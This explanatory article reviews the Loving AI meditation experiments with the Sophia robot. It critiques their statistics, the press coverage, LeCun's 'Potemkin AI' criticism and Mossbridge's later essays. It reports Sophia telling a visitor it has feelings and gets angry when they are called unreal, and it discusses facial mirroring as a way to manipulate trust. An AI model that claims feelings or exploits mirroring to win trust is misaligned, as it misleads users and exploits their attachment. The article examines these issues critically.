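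The team had tried four such predictions. With four tests at the usual 0.05 threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach about 19%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The result easily meets this stricter threshold. However, the correction accounts only for those four tests, not for the choice of that one moment from a 25-minute session or those two emotions from seven. Mossbridge and colleagues did not say whether they made these choices before they saw the data. They also hypothesized only that changes in emotion would predict changes in feeling, so the opposite pattern, with happiness predicting love, would have confirmed their hypothesis equally well.

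The finding could still be real, since people who are deeply moved often look close to tears. But the network confused sad faces with neutral ones, so a rise in "sadness" may only mean that a face had relaxed. In that case, the people who relaxed most reported the most love, which is plausible and much less surprising. Human judges could test this by rating the videos. The 2017 report had promised independent coders, but the 2018 paper gives no ratings from them.

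The team used a second regression to test whether mirroring made people feel better. They ran the emotion network on simultaneous videos of the participants and the robot or avatar, and measured how closely the two faces matched on each of the seven emotions. The seven scores predicted the change in pleasant mood (r² = 0.676, p < 0.008). Mood tended to improve when the faces matched on surprise and worsen when they matched on fear. Hanson Robotics' *The Making of Sophia*, a summary of a longer team report from 2019, gives a similar result and also links matching happy expressions to better mood.

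Those figures are consistent with a sample of about 23 people, which is very few for seven predictors. With a sample that small and that many predictors, random data would give an average r² of about 0.32, so the true relationship is probably a good deal weaker than 0.676 suggests. If Mossbridge's later account is right, two of the seven scores also measured matching on emotions that Sophia was not trying to copy. The result about fear is still believable, since a meditation teacher who looks frightened would soothe few people.

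### Did Sophia cause the change?

Neither experiment included people who meditated alone, meditated with a human guide, or sat quietly for the same length of time. Any of these might have produced the same increases. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* advises treating conclusions as tentative when a design cannot separate the effect of an intervention from the effect of time.

Two studies with a different humanoid robot, Pepper, show how much a comparison group can affect the interpretation of results. In *Robot-Assisted Mindfulness Practice* (Alimardani, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2020), Pepper guided 14 novices through a six-minute breathing meditation and gave another 14 a lecture about mindfulness. The meditators' scores for positive minus negative feelings rose by 8.2 points on average and the lecture group's by 6.8, which was not a significant difference. Without the lecture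 group, readers might have credited the whole gain to the meditation.

Bodala, Churamani and Gunes (2020), in *Creating a Robot Coach for Mindfulness and Wellbeing*, came closer to the comparison Loving AI needed. They randomly assigned 18 people at Cambridge to five weekly sessions with either an experienced human coach or a Pepper robot that the same coach operated and spoke through. Both groups felt calmer and more relaxed by the end of their sessions. The groups, with nine people each, were too small to show that the robot was as good as the human, but the results do show that getting calmer in a mindfulness session isn't evidence that robots have a special effect. Neither study measured love, so they don't refute Loving AI's main result, which no one appears to have tried to replicate.

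Mossbridge and colleagues relied heavily on the one comparison they had. People who heard only Sophia's voice reported no change in love and very little in unconditional love, while those who could see the robot or the animated face reported larger increases. The team argued that the increases therefore came from the technology and not from response bias, the tendency to give the answers a researcher seems to want. This is reasonable, because all three groups answered the same questions and talked with the same AI, so a general wish to please should have raised everyone's scores. The voice-only group is also the closest in the study to people meditating with an audio recording, so if their scores really were flat, the meditation alone was not enough to produce the increases.

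However, the team never tested whether the groups differed. The rise in unconditional love was significant with the robot (p < 0.05), just short of significance with the face-and-voice avatar (p < 0.07), and minimal with the voice. The rise in love was not significant in any of the three groups on its own. An effect can be significant in one group but not in another even when it is nearly the same size in both, particularly if the groups are small. Researchers have to compare the changes directly to claim a difference, but many do not. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles that found this mistake in about half of those where it could arise.

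The groups were very small. Mossbridge and colleagues gave only the total number of people, but the group sizes can be worked out from the sadness and happiness regression, which they ran separately for each group. With two predictors and n people, p = (1 − r²)^((n − 3)/2). The published figures for the robot (r² = 0.482, p < 0.03) fit 14 people, and those for the face-and-voice avatar (r² = 0.713, p < 0.007) fit 11. That leaves ten for the voice alone, where the regression was not significant (r² = 0.048, p > 0.80). With ten people, a real increase of moderate size would often fail to reach significance.

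Response bias could also differ between the groups. People who have just met a famous robot may expect to feel something and may want to be kind about it, unlike people who have listened to a blank laptop. The team tried to limit these expectations by not telling participants that the conversation would concern self-transcendence, and Mossbridge noted that the robot never mentioned love in the pilot. But the questionnaires did mention love, and participants filled them in both before and after talking with Sophia.

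People probably felt somewhat more loving after these sessions than before, and seeing a face may have helped. The experiments don't show how much of the change Sophia caused.

### What became of the software

The project's code was developed for only about three years. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the first Loving AI repository to July 2017 and its last change to 3 April 2018. A month later the team's dialogues appeared in a second repository, ported from ChatScript to Ghost, so the California participants probably heard much of the same material as those in Hong Kong. That repository last changed on 22 February 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms. The code for reading and mirroring faces last changed in July 2020.

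Repeating experiment 2 with the original system would now be difficult. OpenCog marks the collection that contained Ghost and OpenPsi as obsolete since 2021 and warns that some of the code won't compile. Its project overview lists Ghost and the Hanson robot software among the components its developers have abandoned.

Goertzel has kept working on the ideas behind OpenPsi. In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) propose a new design for agents that converse in text, and stress that it is not a direct port of the old system. One of their two example agents, a contemplative companion, has a need called "nurturing". The design keeps this need within an acceptable range instead of maximising it, so that the agent does not behave "like some pathological caretaker".

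## How was the project presented to the public and the press?

Mossbridge started the press coverage herself. Merritt Baer, who worked for the US government and wrote about technology, had argued in The Daily Beast that robots can be sexist because flawed people program them. Mossbridge wrote to her, wondering whether male AI developers would have better ideas if they spent more time with their children and the women they know. The Daily Beast published the resulting interview on 31 January 2017, months before the team tried its software on anyone.

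Mossbridge talked as much about the people who build AI as about the AI. She said scientists discuss funding and equipment but ignore inner influences such as intuition, emotional well-being and friendships with other scientists. She wanted AI developers to understand the power of unconditional love, and users to experience it.

In April the Institute of Noetic Sciences told its followers that "some of the greatest minds" in AI were involved, and asked whether ancient wisdom could guide the design of modern systems. That spring Mossbridge and Goertzel also spoke in San Francisco to Consciousness Hacking, a group whose members use heart-rate monitors and brainwave sensors to observe their emotions and learn to steady them. Barbour quoted Mossbridge as saying that a loving AI could "Enhance the well being of all beings". She expected people who talked with it to feel more unconditional love,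 and then to do more for their own and others' well-being. The trials later tested whether people felt more love but not whether they acted on it, because the team measured feelings, faces and heartbeats, not later behavior.

Goertzel told the same audience that people could use AI to fight each other, to brainwash each other into buying things, or to help each other. Barbour thought afterward that the project "could be the most developed Human-like A.I. in creation". The pilot, run a few months later, used a fairly simple chatbot script.

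On 28 September, after the pilot, Mossbridge told the institute's readers about a participant who said "there's something here" and pointed to his own heart, then to Sophia's chest. "I witnessed human beings feeling love," she wrote. She admitted that the robot sometimes made no sense. She did not mention that only ten people had taken part or that the study had no control group, though the piece linked to the research report, which included both facts.

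Baer wrote about the project again in November, this time for a University of Pennsylvania website. She reprinted Mossbridge's four main findings almost word for word, including the word "we", and again left out the number of participants. But she also worried that people might sexualise or infantilise a robot with a woman's face and name. Mossbridge answered that participants had respected Sophia and thought it "intelligent, kind, and wise". Mossbridge also said that the team had only wanted people to feel love, and hadn't expected them to feel it toward the robot.

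### Citizenship and "Potemkin AI"

By then Sophia was also famous for its Saudi citizenship. In October 2017, at the Future Investment Initiative conference, Saudi Arabia announced that it had made the robot a citizen, the first country to do so, according to Korosec's *Saudi Arabia's Newest Citizen Is a Robot* (2017) in Fortune. The next day Fortune ran a commentary headlined *We're All Getting Played by Sophia the Robot* (2017). Baer called the citizenship "an odd move" given the restrictions on Saudi women, and thought the kingdom probably wanted a more prominent place in AI.

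The best-known criticism came from Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research. On 4 January 2018 he shared an interview with Sophia on Twitter and wrote that the robot was to AI what conjuring is to real magic. He suggested the names "Potemkin AI" and "Wizard-of-Oz AI", and accused the outlet that published the interview of being complicit in a scam. In a later Facebook post, quoted by The Daily Dot, he wrote that many people "are being deceived" into thinking an animatronic puppet is intelligent. He said it had no feelings, no opinions and "zero understanding of what it says".

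LeCun charged that Sophia was not intelligent and that its makers and the media had led people to think it was. Goertzel largely conceded the first point, telling Quartz that Sophia did not have the human-like intelligence to construct its witty replies. Quartz reported that the robot was "really being handed the lines" on Jimmy Fallon's talk show and at the United Nations.

The second charge, that audiences were misled, is harder to dismiss. In Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*, Goertzel said he had never pretended that Sophia was close to human-level intelligence, but the same article noted that Hanson had described it as "basically alive". Goertzel's other replies did not address the charge. He objected that LeCun was treating Facebook's specialised AI as real and Sophia's as fake, when neither company had general intelligence. He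 also attacked Facebook for spreading Russian propaganda and put the criticism down to jealousy.

"Even if you tell them she doesn't understand," he said, "people want to relate to her as a character anyway." This is plausible, since people cry over characters in films without believing in them. But some people who met Sophia went beyond relating to her as a character. The photographer Giulio Di Sturco, who spent several days with the robot, told National Geographic that it had started to pose for him. He didn't know whether an engineer had changed the software or "she went online and did some research".

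### Goertzel's three ways of running Sophia

Goertzel gave a fuller reply in an article for H+ Magazine just after the citizenship announcement, and returned to it in a blog post during the California trials in 2018. Goertzel explained that the team had used three kinds of control system:

- **A script.** An operator lays out speech and movement in advance on a timeline. The company used this for prepared speeches, and sometimes for interviews when journalists sent their questions beforehand.
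- **A chatbot.** The program picks from a large stock of template replies, using context and "a limited level of understanding". Occasionally it takes a reply from the internet or generates one partly at random.
- **OpenCog.** In 2018 this was still mostly in research and development.

Most of Sophia's public appearances had used the first two. Goertzel said he and Hanson preferred not to use scripts in public because they liked not knowing what the robot would say next. He classed the Loving AI pilot as a use of the chatbots and the California trials as a use of OpenCog.

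This account was frank, and it made clear that Sophia used different systems for talk shows and meditation sessions. It was less useful to people watching the robot, because they could not see which system was running. Quartz reported that even Goertzel could not always tell when Sophia was composing an answer from its templates.

Goertzel also mentioned, but did not answer, the question of whether posting clear information online is enough or whether Sophia's creators have a moral duty to correct misconceptions more actively. He called such questions "somewhat peripheral" and expected them to stop being interesting once machines became far more intelligent than people. But participants were meeting the robot at the time, and their beliefs about it could affect what they felt.

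The Quartz reporter noticed that a conversation with Sophia could easily seem better than it was. At the December demonstration in Hong Kong, the robot would give an off-topic answer and then ask a question. Nick Enfield, a linguist who studies conversation, explained that people feel strongly obliged to answer questions. So the person would ignore the irrelevant part, answer the question, and keep the conversation going for both of them. Goertzel said the programmers had made Sophia ask many questions because curiosity was meant to be one of its main traits.

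Enfield also thought people were forgiving because they knew, to some extent, that they were talking to a robot, which gives Goertzel's view some support. The reporter found the meditation "a little hokey" but also noticed something "almost like… liking her".

### Forbes, Deepak Chopra and the podcasts

In her August 2018 Forbes article, Stone distinguished the project's robot from the celebrity Sophia, writing that it was "not strictly Sophia as the web would have you understand her". The code that responded to people's emotions came from OpenCog and Loving AI. Stone wrongly gave the celebrity's citizenship as Dubai's. The robot did not recognise her name, Zara, and called her "Error". But its eyes followed her and it copied her expressions, and she described it as "completely obsessed with me".

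Stone's distinction is fair, so criticism of Sophia's talk-show appearances does not automatically apply to the research. The two were still similar, because writers had prepared the words in both cases, even if the project's software chose among them more freely. The publicity also relied on Sophia's fame, and Hanson Robotics reposted the opening of Stone's article on its own site.

Hanson Robotics went further in *Finding Your Zen with Sophia*, an undated post that appeared after the Forbes article. The company announced that Sophia had led a meditation session with Deepak Chopra, the alternative-medicine author, during a testing phase earlier that year. It said the project was about how AI could communicate unconditional love through conversations adapted to each user. It did not report how Chopra responded, but offered a video, produced by the Loving AI team, of another participant's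 "uncut, unbiased reaction". It recommended the Daily Beast interview as an "excellent overview of the project", although the interview was by then more than 18 months old and contained no results.

On podcasts, Mossbridge kept talking about machines that might experience love themselves. On Human Current in March 2018, she discussed why she thought this was especially important for artificial general intelligence. She also appeared on SingularityNET's podcast that year. In May 2019 Byford and Mossbridge talked to an AI-ethics audience about raising an AI as a parent would, and about whether AI needed a new Turing test for responsibility. The episode notes listed Loving AI as one of Mossbridge's four current projects on love, alongside a study of whether hypnosis could induce unconditional love. The last known experiment with Sophia had taken place 11 months earlier.

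People close to the research could overrate the robot too. In *Making Friends with Robots*, a magazine article from the same period, Schlitz (2019) told readers of Spirituality & Health that Sophia "runs on algorithms programmed for unconditional love, empathy, and compassion". Schlitz was a dean at Sofia University, which hosted the second experiment, and had co-written the study of a year-long community programme that the team cited in support of its approach.

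Schlitz talked with the robot for about half an hour, outside the study, with no set agenda. Sophia told her that it had feelings "like everyone else" and got angry when people called them unreal. Schlitz felt a pang of empathy and apologised. When she asked how it knew what it was feeling, it replied, "My developers and teachers fill me with that kind of data regularly." That is close to LeCun's point, but Schlitz went on to describe Sophia as her "emerging friend". She had noticed the exposed circuit boards at the start of her visit, but they don't seem to have worked as the reminder Hanson intended.

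### Public claims and published results

Mossbridge wrote about the experiments again in a 2023 essay for Big Think, an online magazine. *AI must be emotionally intelligent before it is super-intelligent*, the Michael Dukakis Institute's notice of the essay, includes a short summary that describes Sophia as "leading a revolution in emotional intelligence" and adds, "It worked." In an undated post, Griggs calls the project "groundbreaking" and its results "powerful". Goertzel made the strongest claim, writing that the trials had "definitively proven the point".

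These claims are stronger than the results in the team's own papers.

| Public claim | What the team published |
|---|---|
| Goertzel: "definitively proven the point" | The pilot results were "preliminary and inconclusive", and the 2018 paper reports correlations |
| Hanson Robotics: participants were happier | Mood improved significantly in experiment 1 but not in experiment 2 |
| Hanson Robotics: the effect was stronger for people who could see Sophia | Scores rose more in those groups, but the team did not test the difference |
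| Griggs: "reduced negative emotions" | Facial anger and disgust fell, but facial sadness rose |
| Summary of the 2023 essay: people felt "more loved" | People reported feeling more loving toward others |

The project set out to make people feel loved, but its published results were about the love people felt for others. Mossbridge told Baer that "love arises when we feel loved", and the two may well go together, but the experiments did not show that they do.

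The claims about anger have a similar problem, because they rest on a neural network's reading of people's faces, and someone's face can relax while they are still annoyed. Griggs writes that these "objective measures confirmed" the changes participants reported, but the network measured something different from the questionnaires. Its sadness score also rose, which hardly confirms the "greater positivity" she describes. Griggs has an interest in the result too, since her post ends by inviting AI companies to work with her.

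Hanson Robotics' claim that happiness increased is partly defensible, because the longer report it was summarising may include a separate happiness score and the pilot had also found an increase. But the company told the public about the falls in anger and disgust and left out the rise in sadness, the more surprising result.

The overstatement in the project's publicity was already in the research documents. In the introduction to their 2017 report, Goertzel and colleagues wrote that the pilot demonstrated that suitable robots can "increase human well-being and advance human consciousness", several pages before they warned that the results were inconclusive. In 2018 Mossbridge and colleagues wrote in their conclusions that the conversations "are correlated with" more loving feelings, but their title says that such interactions "Improve Social Welfare". They ended by pointing to "scalable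 treatments for everyday mental health concerns". A journalist who read only the title, the introduction and the last paragraph would have found roughly the same claims that were made to the public.

In September 2023, Sophia's biography for an event of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, described the project much more modestly than before. According to ITU's *Sophia the Robot bio* (2023), Loving AI "seeks to understand how robots can adapt to users' needs", and the biography does not mention unconditional love. Neither Hanson Robotics nor Mossbridge appears to have published anything new about the project in 2025 or 2026.

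### From mirroring to friendship with AI

In her 2023 essay, Mossbridge warned that people can use mirroring to manipulate trust, a warning missing from the early publicity. She already had reason to think so in 2017, when she explained that the team had added blink mirroring because people who blink in time with each other feel closer and like each other more.

In the pilot, she had seen participants' trust as a strength. Most of them said they knew that the robot had no ulterior motives. The robot had none, but a company that owns such a robot can, and a person who feels accepted by the robot may not think about the company. The essay's summary says Sophia did not mirror anger or disgust. Leaving these out would make the mirroring more pleasant but no harder to misuse.

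The following year she took a more trusting view. In *Shifting the Human-AI Relationship*, Mossbridge (2024) argues that people treat AI like a "service animal" and should treat it as a student of humanity instead. The paper, which she wrote with ChatGPT-4o, does not mention Sophia or Loving AI. Its emphasis has moved from the machine's acceptance of the person to the person's respect for the machine, which she expects to benefit both. Her main evidence is the Pygmalion effect, the finding that pupils tend to do better when their teachers expect more of them. A teacher can raise pupils' confidence and motivation, but the paper does not test whether anything similar happens in a chatbot.

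She then considers what might happen if AI systems gain power over people. The usual response is an ethical framework, but she thinks "genuine emotional connections" may work better, because people who like an AI will have a healthier relationship with it "by default". This is hard to reconcile with her warning the year before. If a system can win trust by copying someone's face, a person's liking for it is weak evidence that they should rely on it, and strong attachment might make them slower to notice manipulation.

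The paper credits ChatGPT-4o alone with six design ideas for making AI seem more like a partner. Some could help users judge the AI, such as having it admit mistakes and show a record of what it has learned, provided the record is accurate. Others would mainly make it more likeable, such as having it ask questions that signal curiosity, which Sophia's programmers had already tried.
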